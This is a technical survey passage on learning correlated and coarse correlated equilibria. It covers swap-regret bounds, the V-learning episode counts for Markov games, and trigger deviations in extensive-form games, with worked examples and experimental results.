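Dagan and colleagues' bandit version picks one level at random in each round, plays an action drawn from that level's probabilities, and passes the payoff only to that level. It needs N·(log N/ε)^(O(1/ε)) rounds, where O(1/ε) is some constant times 1/ε. For constant ε this is N up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. So if a learner has to play concrete actions anyway, seeing only its own payoff increases the number of rounds needed for low swap regret by at most logarithmic factors. For external regret, the number of rounds rises from log N to N.

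### Why the exponential dependence remains

Both papers also proved that the number of rounds these fast methods need must grow steeply as the target regret shrinks. Peng and Rubinstein showed that an environment that fixes all its payoffs in advance can force any learner, even one that plays a probability distribution over actions, to have a total swap regret of order T/log T or √(TN), whichever is smaller, up to a factor of N^o(1). An average regret of ε therefore takes either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number exponential in 1/ε. Dagan and colleagues proved lower bounds that are exponential in smaller powers of 1/ε, ε^(−1/6) for payoffs fixed in advance and ε^(−1/3) for an environment that reacts to the learner. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) describes the upper and lower bounds as nearly matching.

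Like the method it defeats, Dagan and colleagues' environment changes at every time scale. It uses a binary tree with one leaf per round, and the game visits the leaves from left to right. In each round, exactly one node on the path from the root to the current leaf gives a reward of 1. Deeper nodes give this reward more often while they are on the path, but they stay on it for less time. A learner that plays a node v while the path runs through v's left child would have earned more by playing the child.

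The learner could still cancel this regret by continuing to play v after the path has moved to the right child, when v still has a payoff and the left child has none. To prevent this, the environment gives every node a twin. Halfway through a node's time on the path, a coin toss decides whether its payoffs move to the twin. With probability 1/4, v's payoffs move but its left child's do not. In that case, v and the left child have payoffs in exactly the same rounds, and the child's are larger, so the learner never has a chance to make up the difference.

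This construction needs about as many actions as rounds. With fewer actions, the environment stays on each path for longer and tosses coins to decide which of two twin actions at the leaf gives the reward. This yields a lower bound of order √(N/T) on the average regret, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors are so large that Dagan and colleagues' lower bound of N/(log^12 N·ε²) rounds is less than one for N = 100 and ε = 0.1. It does not rule out a learner that plays probabilities and needs far fewer than 46,000 rounds in a game of that size.

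### Queries, messages and the size of the record

The same methods reduce the number of queries needed to compute an approximate CE. Suppose a program can look up individual entries of a two-player game's N×N payoff table but does not know the table in advance. It can find an approximate CCE with about N log N queries. For an approximate CE, the best earlier method needed about N² queries, as many as reading the whole table. Using learners at several time scales reduces this to N·(log N)^(O(1/ε)). The program simulates play between the learners and, in each round, samples a few of the opponent's actions and looks up what every action would have earned against them. An approximate Nash equilibrium needs about N² queries, so Peng and Rubinstein's result is the first to show that an approximate CE takes fewer queries than an approximate Nash equilibrium in this model.

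Communication falls even more. If two players each know only their own payoffs, they can agree on an approximate CCE with about log² N bits. For CE, the best earlier protocol needed about N bits, and Peng and Rubinstein's needs (log N)^(O(1/ε)). In their protocol, only the first player runs the learner. It sends a few sampled actions instead of its whole list of probabilities, and the second player plays the best reply to the sample. This keeps the second player's swap regret low in every round without any learning. As with the learners, the exponent grows as ε shrinks. When ε is as small as one over a power of N, any protocol needs a number of bits proportional to N, according to an earlier result that Peng and Rubinstein cite.

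Correlated equilibria also take more space to write down. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, studied how many action pairs must have positive probability in an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player. About log N/ε² pairs suffice for an ε-CCE. A random sample of that size from any CCE is enough to estimate the gain from every fixed action accurately, since there are only 2N such gains. An ε-CE needs about log² N/ε⁴ pairs in the worst case, the square of the number for an ε-CCE. With N = 10^16 and ε = 0.1, these numbers are about 3,700 and 13.6 million, ignoring constants.

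This result uses a zero-sum game in which a coin toss sets each payoff. If a recommendation to the row player narrows the column player's action to a few possibilities, one of the N rows probably does well against all of them, and the row player gains by switching to it. The same holds for the column player. Each recommendation to either player must therefore leave about log N/ε² possible actions for the other, which multiplies to about log² N/ε⁴ pairs of actions.

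This matters for learners when the record of play consists of actions instead of probabilities. After T rounds, such a record contains at most T different action pairs, so in the worst-case game it cannot be an ε-CE before round log² N/ε⁴, whatever algorithm produced it. A record of length log N/ε² can already be an ε-CCE. Soleymani and colleagues point out that this rules out bandit algorithms that rely on a short record of actual play to establish an approximate CE.

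### Problems with structure

In many problems the actions are combinations, such as routes through a network or sets of products to display. Kontogiannis and colleagues study a bandit learner that picks up to m out of d elements and observes only the total reward of its choice. Treating every combination as a separate action makes N as large as d^m. Their method also averages learners that update at different speeds, but it uses the single observed reward to estimate every element's reward and gives this estimate to all of the learners. The swap regret is of order T·log(d log T)/log T, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy depends on d rather than N. For several standard problems, including shortest paths and spanning trees, each round also takes little computation.

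Choosing 10 of 20 elements gives 184,756 actions. Ignoring constants, this method takes about 46,000 rounds to reach an average regret of 1/2, and Ito's takes about 1.4 × 10^11. Doubling the hidden constant would raise this method's figure to about 6 × 10^10. For an average regret of 0.1, this method takes about 4 × 10^31 rounds and Ito's about 3 × 10^12. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that this slow decline in average regret is unavoidable when m is nearly as large as d and T is not too large. Their guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of Dagan and colleagues, because it compares the learner with each rule's average result, not with the rule that turned out best after the draws.

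Structure can also remove the exponential. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, consider a learner that picks a number between 0 and 1 in each round. Its loss is a convex function of that number and never changes faster than the number does. A forecaster who predicts the median of some quantity faces this problem. There are infinitely many actions, but neighbouring ones have similar losses, so the simplest approach is to allow only k evenly spaced numbers. Rounding then adds about T/k to the regret over T rounds, and swap regret over the k actions is about √(Tk). The two terms are equal at k = T^(1/3), which gives a total of about T^(2/3).

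No fixed grid does much better. If the loss is always the distance to the same unknown point, the grid needs about √T numbers for one to be close enough. But if the losses are noisy, a grid that fine leaves too few rounds for each number, and some replacement looks better in hindsight by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore use several grids at once, a fine one when the next loss is nearly predictable and a coarse one when it is uncertain. This lowers the swap regret to about √T·log T, and they prove that no method can do better than √T. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed falls from 1/ε³ to 1/ε², the same dependence on ε as for external regret.

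A learner can also make its task easier by controlling fewer deviation rules. When strategies are points in a d-dimensional region, linear swap regret counts only rules that are linear functions of the strategy. The first efficient algorithm for general regions had a regret bound that grew like d⁴√T. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler efficient algorithm with lower regret, and proves that in the worst case no algorithm can beat the order of d√T when T is much larger than d. A 2008 method by Gordon and colleagues already reaches this order, but it needs an impractical amount of computation.

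## How many more episodes does the stronger guarantee take in a Markov game?

V-learning needs about H⁵SA/ε² episodes to learn an ε-CCE of a Markov game and about H⁵SA²/ε² to learn an ε-CE. The two versions differ only in the learner that chooses actions at each state. For a CE, this learner must have low swap regret, which multiplies its regret by √A and so the number of episodes by A. Neither number grows exponentially with the number of players, unlike the number of episodes earlier methods needed.

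### Why joint actions are too many to learn one by one

Ten players with ten actions each have 10^10 joint actions in every state. The multiplayer algorithm in *A Sharp Analysis* estimates the rewards and next-state probabilities of every joint action, then computes an equilibrium by backward induction. This takes about H⁴S²·A₁A₂⋯Aₘ/ε² episodes, where m is the number of players and Aᵢ is player i's number of actions. With S = 10 states, H = 5 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε = 0.5 (a tenth of the highest possible total), the ten players need about 2.5 × 10^15 episodes. This count and those below leave out constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise. Multiplayer versions of Q-learning have the same problem because they store a value for every joint action.

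Song and colleagues cite proofs that the number of samples needed to find a Nash equilibrium must grow exponentially with the number of players, even in a one-shot game with two actions per player and noiseless payoffs. CE and CCE avoid this in a one-shot game because each player can run its own regret-minimising learner. The learner only has to find which of its own actions would have done better against what the other players did, so it doesn't need the payoff of every joint action.

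In a Markov game, an action's payoff also includes the value of the state it leads to, which depends on how everybody plays from there. *V-Learning* cites results that rule out an efficient learner over whole policies. It instead has each player run a separate small learner for each state at each step.

### One bandit learner for each state and step

For every state s and step h, each player keeps an estimate V_h(s) of its future reward, a count of visits, and a bandit learner with its own probabilities over the player's actions. In the example this makes 50 learners per player. The players do not communicate during training or need to see each other's actions or rewards. On every visit to s at step h, a player does the following.

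1. It draws an action from the bandit learner's current probabilities, and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates its estimate to (1 − α)V_h(s) + α[r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β], where α is a step size and β a bonus.
3. Wherever it uses the estimate, it caps it at H + 1 − h, the most that a player can earn from step h onwards.
4. It gives the bandit learner the loss of the chosen action, [H − r − V_{h+1}(s′)]/H, which lies between 0 and 1.

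A player therefore stores only H·S values, however many other players there are. The bandit learner's losses do not come from a fixed distribution, because the other players keep changing their behaviour and the player keeps revising its estimates for the next step, so the learner needs a regret guarantee that holds for any sequence of losses.

The step size on the t-th visit is (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives recent visits much more weight than a plain average would. With H = 5, the last three of ten visits carry 82% of the weight. Early visits used poor estimates of the next state's value, so the player has to discount them quickly. But the estimate is then based on roughly the latest t/H visits instead of all t, which accounts for one of the factors of H in the final bound.

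The bonus deliberately makes the estimates too high. It covers the bandit learner's possible regret at a state plus the sampling noise, so V_h(s) is very likely to be at least what the player could earn from there by deviating. A rarely visited state therefore keeps a high value, which makes the actions that lead there look attractive, and the players return until they know the state better.

### The regret condition

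After t visits, let wᵢ be the weight of the i-th visit in the estimate, πᵢ(a) the probability of action a on that visit, and ℓᵢ(a) its expected loss. For a CCE, the bandit learner must satisfy

Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₐ πᵢ(a)ℓᵢ(a) − ℓᵢ(b)] ≤ ξ(t) for every action b and every number of visits t,

with high probability. This is external regret with the same weights as the value estimate. For a CE, the condition becomes

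Σᵢ wᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a)[ℓᵢ(a) − ℓᵢ(φ(a))] ≤ ξ(t) for every rule φ and every t,

which is weighted swap regret. Any bandit learner that meets the relevant condition will do. *V-Learning* uses follow-the-regularised-leader, for which ξ(t) is of order √(HA/t) for external regret and A√(H/t) for swap regret. The ratio is √A, the same as between the bandit bounds for external and swap regret in one-shot games.

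After t visits to a state, the bonus is proportional to √(H³A/t) in the CCE version and to A√(H³/t) in the CE version. With H = 5, A = 10 and a constant of 1, the CCE bonus falls to 1 after 1,250 visits, while the CE bonus falls to 1 only after 12,500. Until then, the estimate for that state may be uninformative.

### Replaying the training record

The guarantee covers a joint policy that replays the training record. The players' final probabilities need not form an equilibrium, just as in one-shot games. The players need no communication beyond a shared random seed, which they receive before an episode and use as follows.

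1. Draw an episode k uniformly from all K training episodes.
2. At each step, look up how often the players had visited the current state at this step before episode k.
3. Draw one of those earlier visits, using the same weights as the value estimate.
4. Play the action probabilities from that visit, and set k to the episode in which it took place.

For example, the players might draw episode 800, which began in a state they had already visited 799 times. They draw visit 790, which took place in episode 790, and use their probabilities from that episode for the first step. The next state may have had 300 visits before episode 790. If they draw the 295th, which took place in episode 781, they use their probabilities from episode 781 for the second step. Because all players have the same seed and see the same states, they draw the same visits, which correlates their actions.

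The procedure jumps back to an earlier episode at every step because the value estimates are built from earlier episodes. The estimate for episode 800 is a weighted average of terms from earlier visits, each computed using the next state's estimate at that time. Without the bonus, the estimate at the initial state is an unbiased sample of what the replayed policy earns.

A player who deviates could try to infer from the others' behaviour which episode they are replaying. In *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games*, Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give a recursion for a similar replayed policy that shows why this does not help. The most a player can gain by deviating from step h onwards is bounded by the regret at step h plus a weighted average, over the visits that might have been drawn, of the most it can gain from step h + 1 onwards.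 Because the average allows a separate best deviation for every visit, the bound holds even for a player who knows, from the next step on, which visit the others drew.

Each player's record holds up to H·S·K·A probabilities, so in the example, with 1.25 million episodes, the ten players together store about 6 billion. Writing down an arbitrary correlated policy would take H·S·10^10 = 500 billion numbers, even if it depended only on the state and the step. With few enough players, the record is larger than the written-out policy. For two-player zero-sum games, *V-Learning* gives a variant that lets each player keep a single table of probabilities for each state and step.

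### From √A in the regret to A in the episodes

Both versions have the same final bound. The gain from the best deviation is at most of order

(H²S/K)·Ξ(K/S) + √(H⁵S/K),

where Ξ(t) is the sum of the regret limits ξ(1) to ξ(t). One factor of H undoes the scaling of the losses, and another adds up the H steps. The worst case spreads the K episodes evenly over the S states, which gives each state K/S visits.

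For external regret, the sum of √(HA/t) over K/S visits is of order √(HAK/S). Multiplying by H²S/K bounds the gain from deviating by √(H⁵SA/K), which falls to ε once K reaches H⁵SA/ε². For swap regret, the per-visit bound A√(H/t) sums to A√(HK/S), so the bound on the gain becomes A√(H⁵S/K) and reaching ε takes H⁵SA²/ε² episodes. The swap-regret bound is larger by a factor of √A, but it takes A times as many episodes to reach ε because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes.

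The table applies this to the example with ten players, 10 states, 5 steps, 10 actions and ε = 0.5.

| | CCE | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Learning every joint action | H⁴S²·A₁⋯Aₘ/ε² = 2.5 × 10^15 | the same |
| V-learning | H⁵SA/ε² = 1.25 million | H⁵SA²/ε² = 12.5 million |
| Lower bound for any method | H³SA/ε² = 50,000 | the same |

With two players, A² is also the number of joint actions, so the CE version of V-learning has a smaller bound than learning every joint action only if there are more states than steps. The CCE version still saves a factor of A. With three or more players, both versions scale better with A than learning every joint action.

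### What the lower bound leaves open

The lower bound in the last row of the table comes from single-player problems. These are Markov games in which every other player has only one action, so both CE and CCE require the remaining player to act nearly optimally. Any method therefore needs at least H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case for either equilibrium. V-learning exceeds this by a factor of H² for a CCE. One factor of H comes from the step size, and *V-Learning* suggests that a finer analysis of the bandit regret could remove the other.

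For a CE, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H²A. The lower bound doesn't show whether the factor A is necessary, because conditional deviations give a single player no advantage over unconditional ones. One-shot games don't settle the question either, because the upper and lower bounds for bandit swap regret are far apart at small ε. When ε is a fixed constant, N rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and one step, so no lower bound proportional to A² can hold for all games at every accuracy. The factor might still be necessary at small ε or with many states.

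### Parallel and later bounds

Two other groups adapted the same approach to several players at about the same time. Song and colleagues' algorithms also need H⁵SA/ε² episodes for a CCE, but for a CE they need H⁶SA²/ε², which is 62.5 million in the example. The additional H comes from a different swap-regret learner. Mao and Başar cover only CCE, which takes H⁶SA/ε² episodes.

*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the weighted regret condition, which complicates the analysis. It divides the visits to each state into stages, each longer than the last by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. With H = 5, the stages last 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 visits, then 12, and so on. The player updates its value estimate only at the end of a stage, using that stage's average, and then restarts its bandit learner from equal probabilities.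 The next states' values still change within a stage, but every visit counts equally, so an ordinary regret bound is enough. The most recent complete stage contains roughly a fraction 1/H of all visits, so the method discards old data about as fast as V-learning does. It learns a CE in H⁵SA²/ε² episodes, the same number as V-learning.

These CE results do not all cover the same deviations. The strategy modifications in the stage-based paper by Mao and colleagues cannot use the history of the episode, unlike those in *V-Learning* and the paper by Song and colleagues. Two results with the same episode count can therefore have guarantees of different strength.

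For CCE, later work has extended the approach further. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists methods that learn a Markov CCE, in which play depends only on the step and the state, with a number of samples polynomial in A. One of them handles large state spaces by having each player approximate its own values with a linear function. (Policies that must also be the same at every step are a different matter, because finding even an approximate CCE of that kind can be PPAD-hard.)

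Learners don't need to explore if they have a simulator that can start from any state and any joint action. According to Wang, an algorithm by Li and others finds a CCE in this setting with about SH⁴(A₁ + ⋯ + Aₘ)/ε² samples. A sample is one transition, and an episode contains H transitions. In the example, the simulator method uses 2.5 million transitions, while V-learning uses 6.25 million over its 1.25 million episodes. The simulator's advantage shrinks as players join, because its bound depends on the sum of their action counts and V-learning's depends on the largest.

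Wang's own result is for robust CCE, in which each player judges a joint policy by its worst-case return when the real transition probabilities may differ somewhat from the simulator's. Other methods rely on getting an unbiased estimate from a single observed next state, which isn't possible for worst-case values. For example, suppose two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and an adversary may shift half of the probability to another state. The worst-case values are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4, but averaging the two transitions before taking the worst case gives 0. Wang's learner instead draws a batch of next states from the same joint action and estimates the worst case from the batch. The number of rounds and the batch size both grow like 1/ε², so the total number of samples grows like 1/ε⁴, but it grows with A instead of the number of joint actions. In Wang's comparison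 of simulator methods for robust games, the three bounds that don't depend on the number of joint actions are all for CCE, while the one that also covers CE does depend on it.

### More feedback, but the same factor

Players who see more than their own reward could learn faster. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games in which a player's immediate reward depends only on the state, its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as the total demand for electricity. A player who knows its own reward function and observes the summary can compute what each of its actions would have earned in that step, but it still does not know which state the actions it did not take would have led to.

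Their algorithm keeps the stages of the earlier method and adapts their length to how much the total fluctuates. Its bandit learner combines the computed immediate rewards of all actions with the estimated future value of only the chosen action. It also predicts the next immediate rewards from past totals. For a CE, the player runs one copy of this learner per action, as in Ito's method.

The episode counts remain H⁵SA/ε² for a CCE and H⁵SA²/ε² for a CE. The additional feedback tightens the error bound for each stage but doesn't improve its dependence on A, because the unobserved future value can be far larger than the immediate reward. At the first of five steps, the immediate reward is at most 1, while future rewards can total up to 4. Mu and colleagues show that if a player can predict the future value of every action to within a margin proportional to 1/√A, a modified version of the CCE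 learner no longer has the factor √A in its error for each stage. They prove no such improvement for CE.

### Self-play when every payoff is visible

Episode counts include the episodes needed to find out what actions do. Several papers remove that need to study the learning itself, using the full-information setting. There, each player learns in every round what each of its actions would earn on average at every state against the others' current policies. The number of rounds T then measures computation rather than experience. In this setting, a classic regret-minimising learner reaches an error of order 1/√T, and optimistic learners reach about 1/T.

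An optimistic learner adds a prediction of the next payoffs, usually the latest payoffs, to the totals it uses to choose actions. If two actions have totals of 10 and 12 and last earned 1 and 0, it acts as if the totals were 11 and 12. Its regret then depends on how much the payoffs change from round to round rather than on the number of rounds. When all players learn this way with small learning rates, each changes its probabilities slowly, so the others' payoffs also change slowly and the predictions are nearly right. Each player's regret bound has a positive term for changes in the others' probabilities and a negative term for changes in its own. These terms cancel when summed over the players, so the total regret grows like log T, where T is the number of rounds.

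This argument bounds the sum of the players' regrets, but an equilibrium needs a bound on the largest. Swap regret is never negative, so no player's swap regret can exceed the sum. External regret can be negative, so one player's large negative regret can cancel out another's positive regret in the sum. As a result, the weaker guarantee had the slower proven rate in T. In the 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues, the CE error falls like A^2.5·log T/T, while the CCE error falls like log A·log⁵T/T.

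Every ε-CE is also an ε-CCE, so the faster rate in T was already available for CCE, but with a factor of A^2.5. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduces that factor to (log A)², giving a CCE error of order (log A)²·log T/T. In its learner, each player also chooses a scale between 0 and 1 for its strategy, which works as a learning rate and falls when the player has done much better than every fixed action. The analysis compares the scaled strategies. A strategy scaled down to almost nothing earns almost nothing, so the regret is never negative and the argument for swap regret applies.

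The next table gives the explicit constant that multiplies m·H^3.5·log T/T in each theorem's bound. It leaves out a small term in the CCE bound.

| Actions per player | CCE | CE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,000 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 330,000 | 1.9 million |
| 100 | 1.3 million | 610 million |

With two actions, the CCE and CE bounds are almost equal, but with a hundred the CE bound is over 400 times larger. The constants are so large that the theorems guarantee little in practice. With two players, 5 steps, 10 actions and ε = 0.5, they require about 8 billion rounds for a CCE and 54 billion for a CE. Mao and colleagues say they did not try to keep the constants small.

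Simulations in both papers converge at the predicted rate in T, but they use games with two players, two states and two actions per player. With two actions, CE and CCE coincide in a one-shot game, so these experiments cannot show how the number of extra episodes needed for a CE grows with A. The upper bounds also do not prove that a CE must take this many more episodes, since the number needed by a better algorithm might grow with a smaller power of A.

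### A smart grid with ten households

Neither of two larger experiments published in 2026 measures the factor A directly. Mu and colleagues test only the CCE version of their algorithm, in a simulated electricity grid where ten households with solar panels share a 12 kWh battery. In each of five periods, every household chooses to consume 2, 3 or 4 kWh, and the price rises with total demand. The state consists of the current renewable output and the battery's charge. Households know the pricing rule, so they can work out total demand from the price.

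Each method trained for 20,000 episodes with five random seeds. The main measure is the most any household could gain over an episode by switching to its best response, with each period's reward scaled between 0 and 1.

| Method | Gain from deviating from the final policies | Reward per household (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate feedback | 0.332 | 12.87 |
| Earlier stage-based V-learning | 0.364 | 12.85 |
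| Same algorithm without aggregate feedback | 0.372 | 12.77 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 0.812 | 14.63 |
| Rule that follows renewable output | 1.678 | 13.00 |

The extra feedback reduces the gain from deviating by about 9% compared with the earlier stage-based method. Deep Q-learning earns the households more and burns less fuel, but a household could gain more than twice as much by leaving its policy. The rule under which households use more power when more renewable output is available needs almost no conventional generation, but it leaves the largest gain from deviating. Both methods depend on households not deviating even though they could earn more by doing so.

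V-learning's theorem covers the replayed policy, but all the gains in the table are for the final policies. For the replayed policy, Mu and colleagues report a gain of 0.138 for their own algorithm and no figure for the others. On the original scale this is about 1.4 yuan, roughly a tenth of what a household earns. The game has 39 states, so guaranteeing a gain this small with the bound H⁵SA/ε² would take about 19 million episodes, almost a thousand times as many as the experiment used.

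### Deep learning with a swap-regret penalty

*Phi-Actor-Critic* brings conditional deviations into deep reinforcement learning, where there are too many states for a table. A central neural network estimates the value of each joint action and predicts how much an agent would have gained by choosing each alternative action. The agents maximise their total reward subject to a limit on each agent's predicted regret. When an agent's predicted regret exceeds the limit, training gives that regret more weight in the objective. The method ignores the limit at first so that the agents explore, because they cannot estimate the regret of actions they have never tried.

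The predicted regret is stricter than swap regret, because the method discards negative differences for each joint action before averaging. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium of Chicken, for example, swap regret is zero but the method's measure is 1/3. In a third of draws both players are told to yield, and either could gain 1 by daring. The method counts this gain but not the loss of 2 from daring when the other player dares. A limit of zero would allow only joint actions in which every player's action is a best reply to what the others actually do, so the limit must be above zero for the method to reach equilibria like Aumann's.

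In three tests with simulated particles, the method earned moderate rewards and had low measured regret. Each test had five runs and 30,000 episodes of 25 steps.

- In a cooperative task in which agents must spread out over landmarks, it had the best reward, −42.2, against −53.6 for the best of four established methods. Another of these, COMA, had a cumulative regret of only 44, compared with 460 for the new method, but its reward was −91.2. Low regret alone does not pick out a good equilibrium.
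- In a pursuit game with mixed interests, the new method's cumulative regret was 482 and its reward 12.6. MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, had a regret of 1,085 and a reward of 227.7. The difference in regret between agents was 54 under the new method and 2,192 under MAPPO, and the paper reads such large differences as consistent with winner-takes-all behaviour.
- Without the term that steers agents towards actions they regret not having taken, the reward in the pursuit game stayed at 12.5, but regret rose to 1,933, with a standard deviation of 2,007 across runs.

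The largest test was Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many. After 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, agents trained with the new method collected a total reward of 134 apples, against 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX, which learns a joint value for the whole group. MAPPO shared its rewards more equally, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of 0.18 against the new method's 0.26. On an index that multiplies total reward by equality, the new method scored 99.4 and MAPPO scored 95.5 with a standard deviation of 7.6, so the overall advantage is small.

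The evidence that the Harvest agents are close to a correlated equilibrium is weaker than the reward figures. The reported gap is the largest regret that the method's own network predicts, not the gain a separately trained agent gets by deviating. The paper also doesn't test a version of the method that penalises only unconditional deviations, so its results do not show what controlling the conditional ones adds or how much more training it requires.

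## Which deviations can learners control when players cannot see the whole state?

A poker player knows their own cards but not their opponents', so a learner cannot keep separate probabilities for each state as it does in a Markov game. In an extensive-form game, a plan names one move for each group of positions that look the same to the player (an information set). The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree, which rules out storing a weight for each one. Learners can still control external regret over plans by working at each information set separately. With more computation, they can also control several kinds of deviations that use the recommendations.

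### Why plans multiply

*Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game tree in which player 1 first chooses move 1 or move 2. After move 1, player 2's reply takes player 1 to one of two information sets. Player 1 chooses between moves 3 and 4 at one and between moves 5 and 6 at the other. After move 2, player 1 does not see player 2's reply and chooses between moves 7 and 8.

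A plan that starts with move 1 must cover both replies, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 plans. A plan that starts with move 2 needs only one further choice, which gives 2 more. We therefore add the plan counts across a player's own choices and multiply them across what the player may observe. A player who receives one of 52 cards and then has two possible moves has 2^52 plans, about 4.5 × 10^15.

The same player needs only 104 numbers to describe a strategy, one for each combination of card and move. In a deeper tree, the number for a move is the product of the probabilities of the player's own moves up to and including that one. If player 1 picks move 1 with probability 1/2 and then move 5 with probability 1/5, the number for move 5 is 1/10. The probability of reaching an ending is one of these numbers times factors the player does not control. Expected payoffs are therefore linear in these numbers,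 and the strategies form a region with flat sides whose corners are the plans.

### One learner per information set

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich and others introduced in 2007, gives each information set its own external-regret learner.

1. It plays the probabilities that the learners propose.
2. For each information set and each move there, it computes what it would earn by steering towards that information set, making that move and then returning to its current strategy. It weights the result by the probability that chance and the other players let it get there.
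3. It gives these values to the information set's learner as payoffs.

If the learner at every information set has low regret, the player also has low regret for not having followed any fixed plan. The current strategy can be changed into the plan one decision at a time, by following the plan for the first k decisions and the current strategy afterwards, and increasing k. Each increase changes the payoff only at the information sets that the plan reaches at the newly switched decision, and the change equals the payoff difference that the learner there receives. Summed over all decisions and rounds, these changes show that the player's regret for not having followed the plan equals the sum of the learners' regrets at the information sets that the plan reaches.

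With X information sets, a method of this kind keeps external regret to the order of √(XT), up to logarithmic factors and powers of the game's length, and this is the best possible order. Exponential weights over all the plans would have about the same regret, because the logarithm of the number of plans is at most X log A, where A is the number of moves at each information set. But it would have to store 4.5 × 10^15 weights in the 52-card example.

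Farina and colleagues call this method and its variants the state of the art for two-player zero-sum games on trees. In other games, if all players keep their external regret over plans low, the record of play approaches a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), in which no player gains by ignoring the mediator and following one fixed plan. The method also rules out gains from heading for one information set, making a fixed move there and then following the recommendations again, because step 2 assumes that the player returns to its current strategy.

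### A card game with five kinds of deviation

A small card game shows how the deviations a learner might control differ. Player 2 secretly lays a coin heads up or tails up. Player 1 then draws a card, red or black with equal chance, and guesses which side of the coin is up. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. Player 2's payoff is always the same, so only player 1 can have a reason to deviate. The mediator draws one of three rows.

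| Probability | Advice if the card is red | Advice if the card is black | Player 2's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | heads | tails | tails |
| 1/3 | heads | heads | heads |
| 1/6 | tails | tails | heads |

The advice for red is right only in the second row, with probability 1/3, and the advice for black is right with probability 5/6, so obeying the advice wins with probability 7/12. The next table gives player 1's best result under each kind of deviation.

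| What player 1 can do | Equilibrium that rules out a gain | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| obey | | 7/12 |
| choose a guess for each card before the game | normal-form coarse (NFCCE) | 6/12 |
| look at the card, then decide whether to hear the advice | extensive-form coarse (EFCCE) | 8/12 |
| hear the advice for its card, then choose | extensive-form (EFCE) | 9/12 |
| hear the advice for the other card instead | linear | 10/12 |
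| hear the advice for both cards | degree two | 12/12 |

Any fixed guess wins half the time, so the scheme is an NFCCE, but it fails the other four conditions. A player who refuses advice only after drawing red keeps the good advice for black and wins half the time on red. A player who hears the advice for red can do the opposite, which wins in the first and third rows. Following the advice for black on red does even better, because it is right with probability 5/6. A player who hears both pieces of advice can tell the three rows apart and always wins.

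According to *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, every EFCE is an EFCCE, and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. Every linear correlated equilibrium is an EFCE, and every normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), in which players see their whole plan in advance, meets all the conditions in the table.

Each step leaves out some joint distributions. In the card game, a player has only two guesses per card, so any scheme that passes the extensive-form coarse test also passes the EFCE test, as in one-shot games with two actions. With three actions, a scheme can pass the first test and fail the second. The same paper gives a game in which two players each choose d, s or ℓ without seeing the other's choice. If either chooses d, both get 2. If both choose s or both choose ℓ, both get 0. Otherwise, the player who chose s gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose the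 mediator picks (s, ℓ) or (ℓ, s) with equal probability. Obeying earns 3 on average and the best fixed action, s, earns 2.5, so the scheme is an EFCCE. But a player who hears ℓ gets 1 by obeying and 2 by choosing d, so it is not an EFCE.

The card game has an EFCE that is not a linear correlated equilibrium. Suppose the coin is fair, the advice for red is always heads, and the advice for black is always right. A player with a red card learns nothing from its own advice, but would always win by following the advice for black. Suppose instead that the two pieces of advice are independent coin tosses, and player 2's coin is tails exactly when they differ. Neither piece alone helps, and this scheme is a linear correlated equilibrium, but a player who heard both pieces would always win.

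### Trigger deviations

*Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced the EFCE, in which players receive each recommendation when they reach the information set it applies to, and receive no more after disobeying one. Its deviations are easiest to describe using triggers, each consisting of an information set and a recommended move. The player obeys until it receives that recommendation at that information set, then ignores the mediator and follows a fixed continuation strategy. In the card game, "on red, if the advice is heads, guess tails" is a trigger deviation.

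*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first uncoupled learning rule whose record of play approaches the set of EFCEs. In an uncoupled rule, no player needs to know the others' payoffs. Trigger regret is what a learner would have gained in hindsight from the best trigger deviation. It is a type of Φ-regret, which is regret measured against a chosen set of replacement rules.

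Farina and colleagues control trigger regret with the method used for swap regret in one-shot games, in which a learner chooses a deviation rule and the player uses a strategy that the rule leaves unchanged. Each trigger has its own counterfactual regret minimiser, which proposes a continuation for the part of the tree below it. Another learner assigns weights to the triggers. The continuations and weights together define one average rule, and the player computes a strategy that this rule leaves unchanged, working from the top of the tree down. The work per round is polynomial in the size of the tree. Trigger regret grows like √T, so after T rounds the empirical distribution of play is, with high probability, an EFCE to within an error of order 1/√T.

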